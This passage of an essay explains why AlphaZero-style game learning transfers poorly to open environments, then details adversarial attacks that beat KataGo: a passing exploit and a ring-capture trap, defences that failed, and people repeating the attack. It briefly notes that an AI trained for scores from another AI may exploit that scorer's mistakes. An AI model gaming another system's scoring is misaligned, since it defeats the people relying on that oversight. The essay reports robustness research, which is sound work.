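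The world can be learned even though it has to be observed, because laws often let a learner infer many facts from a few. A handful of sightings can determine a planet's orbit well enough to predict its position for centuries. A biologist can guess much of a newly discovered bacterium's DNA from its relatives' genomes, but has to sequence the bacterium itself to learn the parts that differ.

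## How open environments differ from a board game

AlphaZero needed no information from outside its own computer, because the rules of Go determine every fact about the game. In a 2017 blog post, *AlphaGo, in context*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy listed other properties that make Go convenient for a learning program. The game involves no chance, both players see the whole board, and the possible moves form a fixed list. A program can simulate the game perfectly and score it quickly and unambiguously. A game lasts only about 200 moves, and large archives of human games exist. Karpathy then compared Go with a contest in which robots pick goods from warehouse shelves, which lacks several of these properties.

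AlphaGo Zero soon showed that the archives of human games were unnecessary. Two properties that Karpathy did not list separately matter more. The rules of Go are known and never change, and the program faces a single opponent, who wins exactly when the program loses.

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine difficulties that engineers meet when they apply reinforcement learning to machines, software and medicine. Some correspond to items on Karpathy's list, such as continuous actions, hidden variables and unclear rewards. Others have no counterpart in Go. A robot can break itself or hurt someone during training, whereas a Go program can lose a million training games without damaging anything. A robot that is losing its balance also has to act within milliseconds, while a Go position stays the same until the program moves. Sensors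 and motors respond with delays, sometimes of unknown length, and the owners of expensive systems want to know why a program did what it did.

### Fixed rules and an exact simulator

AlphaZero's search applied the rules of the game at every simulated move. Silver and colleagues report that while training for Go, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move and played 21 million games in 34 hours. At about 200 moves per game, that is more than three trillion simulations. A robot that needed one minute per attempt would take 40 years to make 21 million attempts, all without look-ahead.

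Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that often only one copy of a system exists, although engineers can sometimes run many robots at once. A single control step can take an hour in some systems and several months in others. Many systems have no simulator to use instead. Data-centre cooling plants are too complicated to model well, and a robot arm that assembles arbitrary objects would need a new model for each object.

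Training also depends on the rules staying the same. AlphaZero's network is trained on the results of millions of games, and earlier results are useful only if the same moves still have the same effects. In a factory, pipes clog and pumps lose efficiency. If no sensor reports the change, a network trained before it receives the same inputs and returns the same estimate, which is now wrong.

### How errors compound in a learned simulator

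A program without a simulator can try to learn one from observations, as MuZero did, and use it to search. Stein (2018), in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, compared this to predicting the next frames of a video. At the time, programs could predict only a few frames before the picture degraded. Generated video has improved greatly since, but it can look plausible without correctly predicting what an action will cause.

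If a learned simulator is right at each step with probability 0.99 and its errors are independent, the chance that a look-ahead of *k* steps contains no error is 0.99ᵏ. This is 90% for 10 steps, 61% for 50 and 37% for 100. To keep 90% of 100-step look-aheads free of error, the simulator would have to be right about 99.9% of the time at each step. Go's simulator makes no errors, so its look-aheads are correct at any depth.

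The calculation is too pessimistic in some respects. Many errors do not affect the decision, and a program can observe the real situation again after every action, so it needs only a good first move from each search. The calculation is too optimistic in other respects. After one wrong prediction, the simulator continues from a situation that may never occur in reality and that its training did not cover, which makes further errors more likely. In a chaotic system, even tiny errors grow quickly.

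Because search picks the action with the best score, it tends to pick actions that scored well by mistake. Suppose a situation has 50 worthless actions, and a simulator wrongly rates each as excellent with an independent probability of 0.01. The chance that at least one looks excellent is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, and the search will then choose one that does. Searching more actions makes such a mistake more likely, so more computing can make the decision worse.

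One remedy is to take fewer, larger steps. At the same accuracy, a plan of ten steps is free of error 90% of the time. Stein describes a simulated robot that had to reach a point about 100 metres away in a university building it had never seen. A simple planner treated unexplored space as empty, so the robot kept entering offices and coming back out. Stein and his colleagues instead defined an action as going to a boundary between explored and unexplored space and looking for a way through. After each action, the robot had either reached the goal or had to choose another boundary. A learned model estimated the probability of success for each boundary, and a tree search like AlphaZero's picked the order in which to try them. The robot avoided most dead ends and arrived much sooner.

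The method made navigation look more like a board game, but people had designed its actions for that one problem. Stein acknowledges that they would be useless for washing dishes, and he leaves open how a program could find such actions for itself.

### Chance and hidden information

AlphaZero's search tree has one branch for each move, because a move in Go has one result. With dice, every move can lead to several positions, and the search has to average over them. Two dice can fall in 21 distinguishable ways, so each turn of look-ahead in backgammon multiplies the number of positions by 21, on top of the choice of moves. This takes more computation but does not prevent strong play. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) reports that Gerald Tesauro of IBM built a backgammon program in the 1990s that reached the level of human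 experts by playing itself. Unlike the probabilities of dice, however, the rate at which a new drug will cause a rare side effect is not known in advance.

Hidden information is a bigger problem for the method. A value network takes in a position and returns one number, but a poker player cannot see the whole position, and the value of a move depends on what the opponent infers from it. In rock-paper-scissors, all three options have an average value of zero against an opponent who plays each a third of the time. A search that ranks moves by value would therefore rate playing rock every time as highly as any other strategy, although an opponent who noticed could then win every round. The correct strategy is to choose each option at random with equal probability, but a ranking of moves does not provide those probabilities. Similarly, the value of a bluff in poker depends on how often the player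 makes the same bet with good cards.

Noam Brown, who built poker programs as a doctoral student, told Quanta Magazine that most strategic interactions in the real world involve hidden information. Poker players can at least list everything that might be hidden. In Texas hold 'em, a player who has seen only their own two cards knows that an opponent holds one of 1,225 possible pairs. A doctor has no complete list of the hidden facts about a patient that could matter. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues make the same point about the wear on a motor and an app user's mood.

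### Moves, game length and the score

AlphaZero's policy network has one output for every possible move. There are 362 for Go, counting the pass, and 4,672 for chess. The program sets the probability of illegal moves to zero. A robot's joints can take any position within a range, so a network can't have one output for every possible action. Engineers can divide each range into steps, but seven joints with ten settings each give ten million combinations.

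The difficulty of choosing an action depends on more than the number of options. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues argue that a program can learn to choose among millions of related actions more easily than among a couple of hundred unrelated ones, because it has to try each unrelated action separately. In an open environment, the best action may also be missing from the program's list of actions. For example, a human negotiator can propose a clause that nobody has thought of before, but a network with one output per listed action could not propose it.

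The length of a game affects how soon a program gets feedback. AlphaZero learns from the result of every finished game of Go, and it finished 21 million games in a day and a half. The effect of a drug therapy or an advertising campaign may take months to appear, and many other things will have happened by then that could also explain it. In Go, search reduces the problem by supplying a training target for each move, but it needs a simulator to do this.

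Everything AlphaZero learned depends on the final score. The value network learns to predict it, the search follows the value network, and the policy network copies the search. If the score is slightly wrong, all three pursue the wrong goal, and a stronger search pursues it more effectively. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos gave Quanta Magazine the example of Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 to engage people. It posted racist insults, which attracted a lot of engagement, and Microsoft removed it within a day. Tay's designers also had not foreseen that users would deliberately teach it to post insults.

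Most real tasks have several goals that conflict. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, trained programs to control simulated robots with the reward

r = (1 − α) · r_task + α · r_safety

where *r_task* measures success at the task, *r_safety* counts how many safety limits the robot respected, and *α* sets the balance. As the team raised *α*, the programs quickly began to respect the limits, but with too much weight on safety they did the task badly. No experiment can determine the right value of *α*, because it depends on what the owner of the robot wants. In Go, half a point decides the game and nothing else counts.

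### A single opponent with opposed interests

Self-play relies on chess, shogi and Go being two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A mathematical theorem guarantees that every such game has a strategy that does at least as well against any opponent as it does against the best possible one. A program can therefore approach that strategy by practising against itself, and then play unfamiliar opponents. Self-play also keeps the difficulty right, because the opponent is always about as good as the program. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that when the program discovers any small thing, its opponent immediately uses it against the program.

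Self-play's guarantee in Go does not hold when players also need to cooperate. If two groups of self-driving cars learned to drive in isolation, one might settle on the left side of the road and the other on the right. Each group would drive safely on its own, but their cars could collide when the groups met. Many other problems, including those in chemistry, have no opponent, so self-play does not help unless someone turns the problem into a contest.

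### Small worlds, stable worlds and kind environments

Scholars in several fields tried to describe this sort of difference before AlphaGo existed. They agree that success in a tidy setting can mislead, but disagree about what makes a setting tidy and whether Go qualifies.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage contrasted two proverbs. "Look before you leap" means listing every state of the world, every act and every consequence, then choosing the act with the highest expected value. "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" means leaving some of that work until later. Savage thought his theory of rational choice applied to small worlds, where looking before leaping is practical. In his example, somebody has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. There are two states (good and rotten) and three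 acts (break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away), so a table with six entries covers every consequence.

Savage did not count chess as a small world in practice, because he thought nobody could play chess, or plan a picnic, by considering everything in advance. The rules of chess define every possible game, but there are too many to go through, whereas nobody can define everything that might happen at a picnic. AlphaZero handled the problem in chess extremely well by sampling a tiny part of the possible games, but its success is no evidence about problems whose possibilities nobody can define.

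In *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer sets out a stable-world principle, which holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data. On this view, Go suits such algorithms despite its size because its rules never change. Gigerenzer's favourite counterexample is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from what people searched for. It missed the swine flu of 2009, which spread outside the usual season, and after Google's engineers revised it, it overestimated later outbreaks. Gigerenzer and colleagues found that, over several years, it was less accurate than a much simpler rule, which assumes that the share of doctor visits due to flu is the same as in the latest available report.

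The principle explains that failure well, but it doesn't establish how much change is too much. Spoken English changes every year, yet programs transcribe it well because engineers can retrain them faster than the language changes. A forecaster would need to compare the speed of change with the speed of learning, and the principle quantifies neither.

In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if its feedback teaches people lessons that fit the situations where they will use them, and wicked if it does not. He describes a New York physician famous for diagnosing typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. The patients did fall ill, so every case seemed to confirm his skill, but he was spreading the disease with his unwashed hands. His observations were accurate and plentiful, but they misled him because he was causing the illnesses he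 predicted. Chance and complexity had little to do with the error.

By Hogarth's standard, Go is a kind environment for AlphaZero because the program trains under exactly the conditions of its matches. A domain can be kind for one learner and wicked for another. A robot trained in simulation, for instance, is in a kind environment only to the extent that the simulation matches the place where it will work. Hogarth's account is more hopeful than Savage's because people can often improve the feedback a learner gets even when they cannot list every possibility.

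The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the most sceptical. In the 1970s, several researchers built programs for "micro-worlds", small artificial domains that they hoped to enlarge and combine. The best known was Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which could discuss and rearrange coloured blocks on a simulated table. It could answer whether it owned a block only by checking for the label "owned", and it had no representation of buying, lending or stealing. Dreyfus argued that adding more domains would not close this gap, because ownership makes sense only to somebody who already understands a great deal about people and what they care about. In his view, every specialised human activity presupposes the everyday world, so that world is not a sum of micro-worlds.

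Savage, Gigerenzer and Hogarth describe differences of degree between board games and open environments, while Dreyfus denied that a game could be extended step by step into an open environment. He was criticizing programs that relied on facts their designers had written down. His criticism has less force against a network that learns from a broad range of human activity, since nobody assembles that activity from micro-worlds. It does apply to starting from Go and adding one complication at a time. If he was right, adding complications will produce harder games that still lack what makes ordinary life intelligible.

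### Arguments from size

Others argue that the world is too big for methods that work on Go. One version of this argument is about how much computation prediction takes. A very small circuit can compute the next position in Go, so a bigger network would predict the board no better, and nearly all the computation can go into choosing moves. Predicting the physical world takes a lot of computation. The world is also partly unknown and random, so deep search helps less even when there is enough computation to do it.

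Slow simulation does make search less practical. If each simulated step took a second, the three trillion simulations in AlphaZero's training would take a single machine about 100,000 years. But the compute needed for prediction is not a good general measure of difficulty. Nim and secure pseudorandom generators both take little compute to run, yet Nim is trivial to master, while the generators are designed to be impossible to predict.

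A second version of the argument imagines the universe filled with tiny Go boards, which would have so many more possible states than one board that the difference becomes one of kind. Almost nothing that predicts the real world reasons about every atom the way Go programs reason about every stone. But forecasters rarely need that much detail, just as Go players don't need to consider the atoms in the stones. An astronomer, for example, can treat a whole planet as a single point.

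The better half of this argument is that an open environment can contain other players' computers. A Go board is far too small to hold a Go-playing computer, so the opponent's computer is never part of the position. A trader's environment includes every other trader's computers. Anyone who trains a network on market prices has to predict what rival networks will do, including how they will react to the first network. Together, the rivals have more computing power than any one of them. This difference from Go remains even if the market's trading rules are simple.

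### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis in 2024. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as the idea that the world is bigger than the agent, the system that learns and acts. Such an agent may lack the capacity to store the best response to every situation, so it should keep learning indefinitely by adjusting an approximate solution to its recent experience. Researchers call this tracking.

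Earlier work expressed the idea by limiting the agent's memory, computing power or energy. Lewandowski and colleagues object that such limits can be arbitrary and hard to build in, and that they may hold back the gains that usually come from making an agent bigger. They instead place the agent inside its environment, an unlimited set of cells that all follow the same local rule. The rule must be rich enough to carry out any computation. Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid, meets this requirement. Each cell is black or white, and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its eight neighbours.

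An agent is then a finite patch of cells, some of which receive input from outside, some of which produce output, and the rest of which hold its internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on its boundary, such a patch is equivalent to an agent that sees only part of an infinite environment. This limits how far ahead the agent can predict. In the Game of Life, predicting one cell one step ahead requires seeing a square of 3 by 3 cells, and two steps ahead requires 5 by 5. Predicting *k* steps ahead requires (2k + 1)² cells, or 40,401 for 100 steps. An agent that sees only a small patch therefore cannot look far ahead, even if it knows the rule. A Go program sees the whole board, and nothing can enter from beyond the edge.

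In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer can in principle make the agent larger than its environment. For example, a table with the right move for every position in Go is finite, so a large enough agent could store it and stop learning. An agent that is part of its environment can never store the right action for every situation, however large it becomes, because those situations also include the agent itself.

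Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal for such agents, called interactivity. An agent scores well if its future behaviour is complex but becomes predictable through continued learning. They estimate interactivity by comparing the prediction errors of an agent that keeps learning with those of a copy that stops. In their tests, ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity. Among deep linear networks, a simplified type that computes only weighted sums, larger ones sustained more of it.

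The proof that an agent is always limited holds without this goal, but the finding that it does worse if it stops learning depends on it. A measure that rewards continued learning will penalise an agent that stops. The tests also used a synthetic problem in which the agent creates its own changing experience. They do not show how much worse a fixed program would do at a practical task such as running a warehouse, which would have to be measured in warehouses.

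The hypothesis also implies that Go is already a big world for any practical computer. Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver, who later led AlphaGo, reported in 2007 that a Go program on a small board did better when it kept adapting to the current situation than when it converged on one fixed solution. Go itself never changes, but even a small board contained more than their program could represent. AlphaZero arguably does something similar when its search calculates new values for the current position, because its network cannot store values for every position. The world outside Go differs in that no computer could ever be large enough to represent it fully.

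### Games that relaxed the conditions

Defenders of Go as evidence can reply that each condition on the list is a matter of degree and that at least one game program has done without it. *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025) emphasises that Go shares a vague specification and an enormous number of possible solutions with robotics, self-driving cars, theorem proving and other hard problems. The comparison holds for the number of solutions but only partly for the specification. What makes a mid-game position good is vague, but programs learned to judge such positions from the final result, which is clearly defined.

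Results since 2017 give the reply considerable support. In January of that year, Libratus, a program by Brown and his adviser Tuomas Sandholm, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em, a game with both chance and hidden cards. Quanta Magazine reports that it finished $1.7 million ahead after 20 days. Libratus computed a strategy made of probabilities and refined it during play, instead of evaluating single positions as AlphaGo did.

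At the start of 2018, the same magazine still described StarCraft II, a war game in which players see only the areas near their own units, as beyond the reach of AI. By October 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. It chose among roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, in games lasting thousands of steps. It first learned by imitating human games, then trained against a league of programs, some of which were used only to find the others' weaknesses.

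OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at the team game Dota 2 in April 2019. In a game of about 45 minutes, the program made around 20,000 decisions, a hundred times as many as in Go. The match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. In 2022, DeepMind's DeepNash won 84% of its games against expert humans at Stratego, where each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and an opponent learns what a piece is only by fighting it.

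Go has a single opponent with opposed interests, whereas in Diplomacy seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. In 2021, researchers at Facebook, now Meta, trained a Diplomacy program from scratch through self-play. It was superhuman at a two-player version, but in the full game, even without negotiation, its style of play was incompatible with programs trained on human games, the same problem as with the two groups of cars. Meta's Cicero, which followed in 2022, learned from human games and conversations and placed in the top 10% of players who took part in more than one game in an online league.

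These results show that the methods can work in games with chance or hidden information. They are weaker evidence that AlphaZero's whole method works in them. AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and DeepNash did not use tree search when they played, and AlphaStar and Cicero learned from human data, which AlphaGo Zero had shown to be unnecessary in Go. Reinforcement learning with huge amounts of simulated play carried over most consistently.

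### Relaxing several conditions at once

A program that can succeed when any one of these conditions is missing may still fail when all of them are. StarCraft II combines hidden information, an enormous number of actions and long games, so a program can succeed with some of the conditions missing at once. But all of these programs trained in software that computed the consequences of actions exactly and determined the winner, and they played their matches under the same rules. These are the conditions that an open environment is least likely to meet.

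The remaining conditions also made up for the ones that the designers gave up. OpenAI Five coped with long games and hidden information by playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months. Its designers could do this only because the game runs as software on thousands of machines. Without a simulator, hidden information and long delays become much harder to overcome, because the usual way to handle both is more practice.

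In 2020, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested the combined effect of nine mild disturbances on four simulated control tasks. Actions and observations each arrived three steps late, rewards arrived ten steps late, and both actions and sensors were slightly noisy. A sensor had a 1% chance of sticking and a 1% chance of dropping out. The robot's physical properties varied a little, and each program received ten irrelevant extra inputs. With any one of these disturbances alone, the programs still performed close to their best. The table gives the average scores, out of 1,000, for D4PG, a leading algorithm at the time.

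| Difficulty | Swinging up a pole on a cart | Two-legged walker | Four-legged walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Mild combination | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium combination | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard combination | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

If nine disturbances each independently reduced the program's score by 5%, it would keep 0.95⁹, or 63%, of that score. On the first three tasks it kept between 52% and 79%, roughly what independent small losses would produce. On the humanoid it kept 11%, and a second algorithm's score fell from 788 to about 1. Delays are one likely reason. If an action takes effect three steps late and responds to an observation that was already three steps old, it is six steps behind events. A four-legged robot can tolerate that delay, but a humanoid may have fallen over by then.

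Neither algorithm was designed for these disturbances, and newer ones would probably score higher. The pattern matters more than the scores, and it became clearer when the team trained programs only on fixed records of earlier behaviour, with no chance to practise, as a hospital or a factory might have to. A program designed for such records learned the two-legged walking task reasonably well when there was no other disturbance. When the mild combination was added, it failed to reach any reasonable level, although programs that could practise under the same combination still got about half their normal score. It failed partly because the records came from programs that had themselves struggled with the disturbances. A real operator would have the same problem, since the logs of a system that is hard to control mostly record poor control.

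## Experiments that change the game, the board or the opponent

In Go, researchers can change the opponent, a rule or the size of the board and keep everything else the same, which is harder to do in open environments. A program has transferred a skill only if it copes with the change without retraining.

### An opponent trained to find mistakes

Self-play should approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so a program that has played millions of games against itself might be hard to beat with unfamiliar moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. David Wu developed KataGo, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does.

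The team kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary could play only legal moves. It could query KataGo's network in any position but had no access to the weights. It trained by playing against KataGo instead of itself, and its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random weights and would have lost every game to the finished KataGo, so the team began with early versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one each time the adversary won often enough.

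The first adversary exploited the Tromp-Taylor scoring rules, which count even dead stones. It secured one corner and left such stones scattered through KataGo's territory. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if the game were over. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo got no points for its territory because of the scattered stones. In 250 sample games, KataGo predicted after its last move that it would win by 135 points on average, but the adversary's next move ended the game with KataGo losing by 86. The adversary won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attack stopped working when KataGo searched as few as 32 positions per move, and a hand-written rule against early passing defeated it completely.

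The team then trained another adversary against KataGo with that rule in place, which exposed a much more serious flaw. This adversary first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group, joining its own stones into a large ring. Over a hundred or more moves, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside and then captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues think even someone who had played for a few months might have seen the danger in time.

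The table shows how often this adversary won. The adversary used 600 simulations per move throughout, and the team estimates that KataGo is stronger than any human when it uses about 128 or more simulations per move.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

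More search helped KataGo. With 500,000 simulations, it found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had made the losing move with 1,600. But adversaries trained against deeper search set longer traps, in which the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance, compared with 6.4 before. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

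The adversary plays Go at the level of a novice. It ranked at about 17 kyu in more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single scale of strength can describe all three results. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

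### People repeat the attack

The adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

People transferred the attack to other programs much better. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each ran 100,000 simulations per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, and beat it even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. According to the team's *Human games* page, he captured the ring in the remaining game too, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

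An experienced player who watched many of these games suggested a reason in the discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, the team's own summary. The adversary had memorised how one network would reply. It often made mistakes that KataGo would not punish, so it never learned that they were mistakes, and a different program might punish them by accident. Human attackers usually prevented this. The adversary thus had a problem similar to KataGo's, since it had learned what worked against the opponent in its training games.

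### Why rings confuse the network

Wu proposed an explanation in an online discussion titled *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. In each layer of KataGo's convolutional network, a point on the board exchanges information only with its immediate neighbours, so the network has to count the liberties of a large group by passing partial totals from stone to stone over many layers. For example, a stone might receive a count of three from the east, add one liberty of its own, and pass a count of four to the west.

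This works for a group that branches like a tree, because each total eventually reaches an end. In a ring, the totals can keep going round. If a ring has 20 stones and three liberties, a total that travels one stone per layer passes every stone twice in 40 layers and reaches six. The network would then rate the ring as far safer than it is. A correct method would need to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training did little to favor the harder method.

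Some evidence supports Wu's explanation. Editing a position to break the ring while leaving the rest of the fight intact usually removes KataGo's misjudgement. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. Clear differences appeared in a few channels at layer 26, and later training on ring positions changed the same channels. But nobody has traced the actual calculation, and Wu put his confidence in the general explanation at a little over 70%.

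If he is right, KataGo reached superhuman strength without fully learning what a liberty is, even though the simulator it trained on applies the definition perfectly. It would have learned a substitute that agrees with the definition in nearly all the positions it met.

### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three ways to repair the flaw. In each case they trained new adversaries against the defended program.

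Wu had already begun the simplest repair in December 2022, when he started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-made ring positions. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but after further training, a version of it won 65% against the December 2023 network at 4,096 simulations. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that it won 27% at 65,536 simulations. Wu added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training, but the next adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring, won 56% against the May 2024 network at 65,536 simulations.

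Another adversary beat KataGo with an attack that involved no ring. KataGo let it capture two stones, apparently playing as if it could take one back, but the recapture would have repeated an earlier position, which the rules forbid. One of the inputs to KataGo's network marks moves that are illegal for this reason. The adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 simulations, but did worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

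The second defence was an arms race. For nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. The last adversary, trained with about a quarter as much computation as the defender, still won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. A separately trained adversary won 81% at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence had increased the computation needed for an attack.

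The third defence also tested Wu's explanation. The team replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. With enough search, it played at the level of top humans, but it still lost 78% of its games at 65,536 simulations to an adversary retrained against it. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games at 512 simulations. Passing messages between neighbours therefore cannot be the whole cause. The rarity of rings in self-play remains a plausible cause, because two copies of a program with the same blind spot are unlikely to build rings or attack them.

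*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network alternating convolutional and transformer layers considerably reduced the success of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues describe that network as more robust but still vulnerable on a fixed set of ring positions. Their own defenders also did well against fixed attacks but failed against attackers that could retrain.

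The variations that defeated each defence look almost the same to people, who can avoid them all once someone explains the basic idea. KataGo trained on many examples and learned to handle particular kinds of ring. Tseng and colleagues hope that a large enough collection of attacks would eventually cover every variation, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. They also suggest methods that search more directly for an unexploitable strategy, such as the one behind the Stratego program DeepNash.

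### Does a flaw found by an attacker matter?

The failed defences count against a prediction by one reader of the team's summary that more training would remove the flaw. That reader called the attack "a curiosity at best", partly because its cause seemed understood. A better reason to discount the attack is that it was deliberate, and so is weak evidence about ordinary use. People had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these flaws before they did. If critical rings appear in fewer than one game in a thousand, the flaw changes fewer than one result in a thousand. Someone who uses KataGo to review their own games can reasonably ignore it. The attack was also hard to find. Adam Gleave, who managed the project, recalls that the team considered cancelling the training run a few days before the adversary began to win.

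The usual argument for taking rare flaws seriously is that open environments contain attackers. A fraudster looks for a transaction that a bank's program misjudges and then repeats it, so its rarity in past data does not protect the bank. KataGo loses less than 0.1% of ordinary games because of one flaw, but it lost 97% of games against an opponent that exploited that flaw. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) measured the difference between deliberate and random interference in small card games, where an adversary removed some of a self-trained player's legal actions. Within one family of simplified poker games, choosing which actions to remove was 2.2 times as effective as removing them at random when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective when it had 5,531. The players did not recover with more training. Attacks may also become easier to find. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*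 (2025) describes a method that can look for situations a trained system handles badly without training an opponent to find them.

An attacker can be another AI system. Engineers often train one AI system to earn high scores from another, and the first may learn to exploit the second's mistakes. Gleave and his colleagues see this as a reason to care about the Go results. A critic answered that people can keep correcting the scoring system, so the main drawback is the need for more human feedback. Gleave replied that this fails when the work is too complex for people to judge.

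Rare situations also arise without an attacker. Suppose a program misjudges 1,000 independent kinds of rare situation, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on a given day. The chance of meeting at least one is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5% per day. Go has few enough kinds of position that KataGo's flaws seldom matter in normal play. A program used in a hospital or on a road might misjudge many more kinds of situation, and its average results would not show how many.

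### New rules for chess

A system can handle a change of rules more easily if its designers can train it again. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), a project with the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, examined nine variants of chess. One forbids castling, a move that brings the king to safety. Another allows pawns to advance two squares from anywhere on the board, and a third allows players to capture their own pieces. The team trained AlphaZero from scratch on each variant and used the resulting games to predict how strong humans would play it. The value of the pieces differed between variants, and some variants produced fewer draws than ordinary chess.

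This is good evidence that the method transfers, at least among closely related games, but not that AlphaZero's skill at ordinary chess would survive a new rule, because no trained network was reused. Retraining was also unusually convenient because the researchers knew exactly what had changed and could rewrite the simulator to match, whereas a factory owner may not know that a pipe has clogged.

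If the experiment had changed only the simulator and kept the old network, the search would still have used the correct legal moves and identified wins correctly. But its estimates for unfinished positions would have come from a network trained on the old game, so the damage would have depended on how much the rule affected those positions.

### Larger boards and different games

A network with one output per point on a 19 by 19 board can't choose a move on a larger one. Shai Ben-Assayag and Ran El-Yaniv avoided this in *Train on Small, Play the Large* (2021) by treating the board as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Their network applies the same calculation to every point and its neighbours, however many points there are. They trained it for three days on small boards for Othello, a game of surrounding and flipping discs. Its skill transferred to a large board it had not trained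 on, where it beat an AlphaZero program that had trained on that board for 30 days.

A larger board can also expose a weakness that does not appear on a smaller one. KataGo uses one network for every board size from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19 and trains it on all of them. The ring adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, where it managed to set up its ring.

Dennis Soemers and colleagues transferred trained networks between different games in *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (2023). They used Ludii, a system that describes more than a thousand games in a common language. From these descriptions, they identified network inputs and outputs that have the same meaning in two games, such as "an enemy piece is here" or "move from this point to that one", and copied the trained weights for those parts. In several cases, the copied network was highly successful in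 the new game without further training, though results depended heavily on the pair of games.

These two experiments give the best support for transfer of skill within board games. In both, people designed the representation so that the old and new games already matched. Outside board games, a learner would have to discover for itself which features of a new situation correspond to old ones.

### Simplified Atari games

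If a program does worse on a harder version of its game, the added difficulty may be the cause. Testing it on an easier version rules out this explanation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on variations of Atari video games without retraining them. The agents' scores fell sharply even on easier versions of the games they had trained on, while people's scores did not. The drops occurred across several algorithms and types of network.

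They explain this by saying that agents learn shortcuts. One of them, Quentin Delfosse, had earlier found a shortcut with other colleagues in Pong, a game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can decide where to move by watching that paddle. If the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, the game becomes easier for a person, but the agent loses its cue and misses the ball.

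Like KataGo's way of counting liberties, a shortcut of this kind gave the right answer throughout training, so replacing it would not have improved the score. The Atari result is more worrying for ordinary use because nobody searched for the worst possible change. It does not show what would happen if the program could search with a correct simulator of the simplified game, which would at least let it foresee the ball going past.

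### Hex as a laboratory for learning

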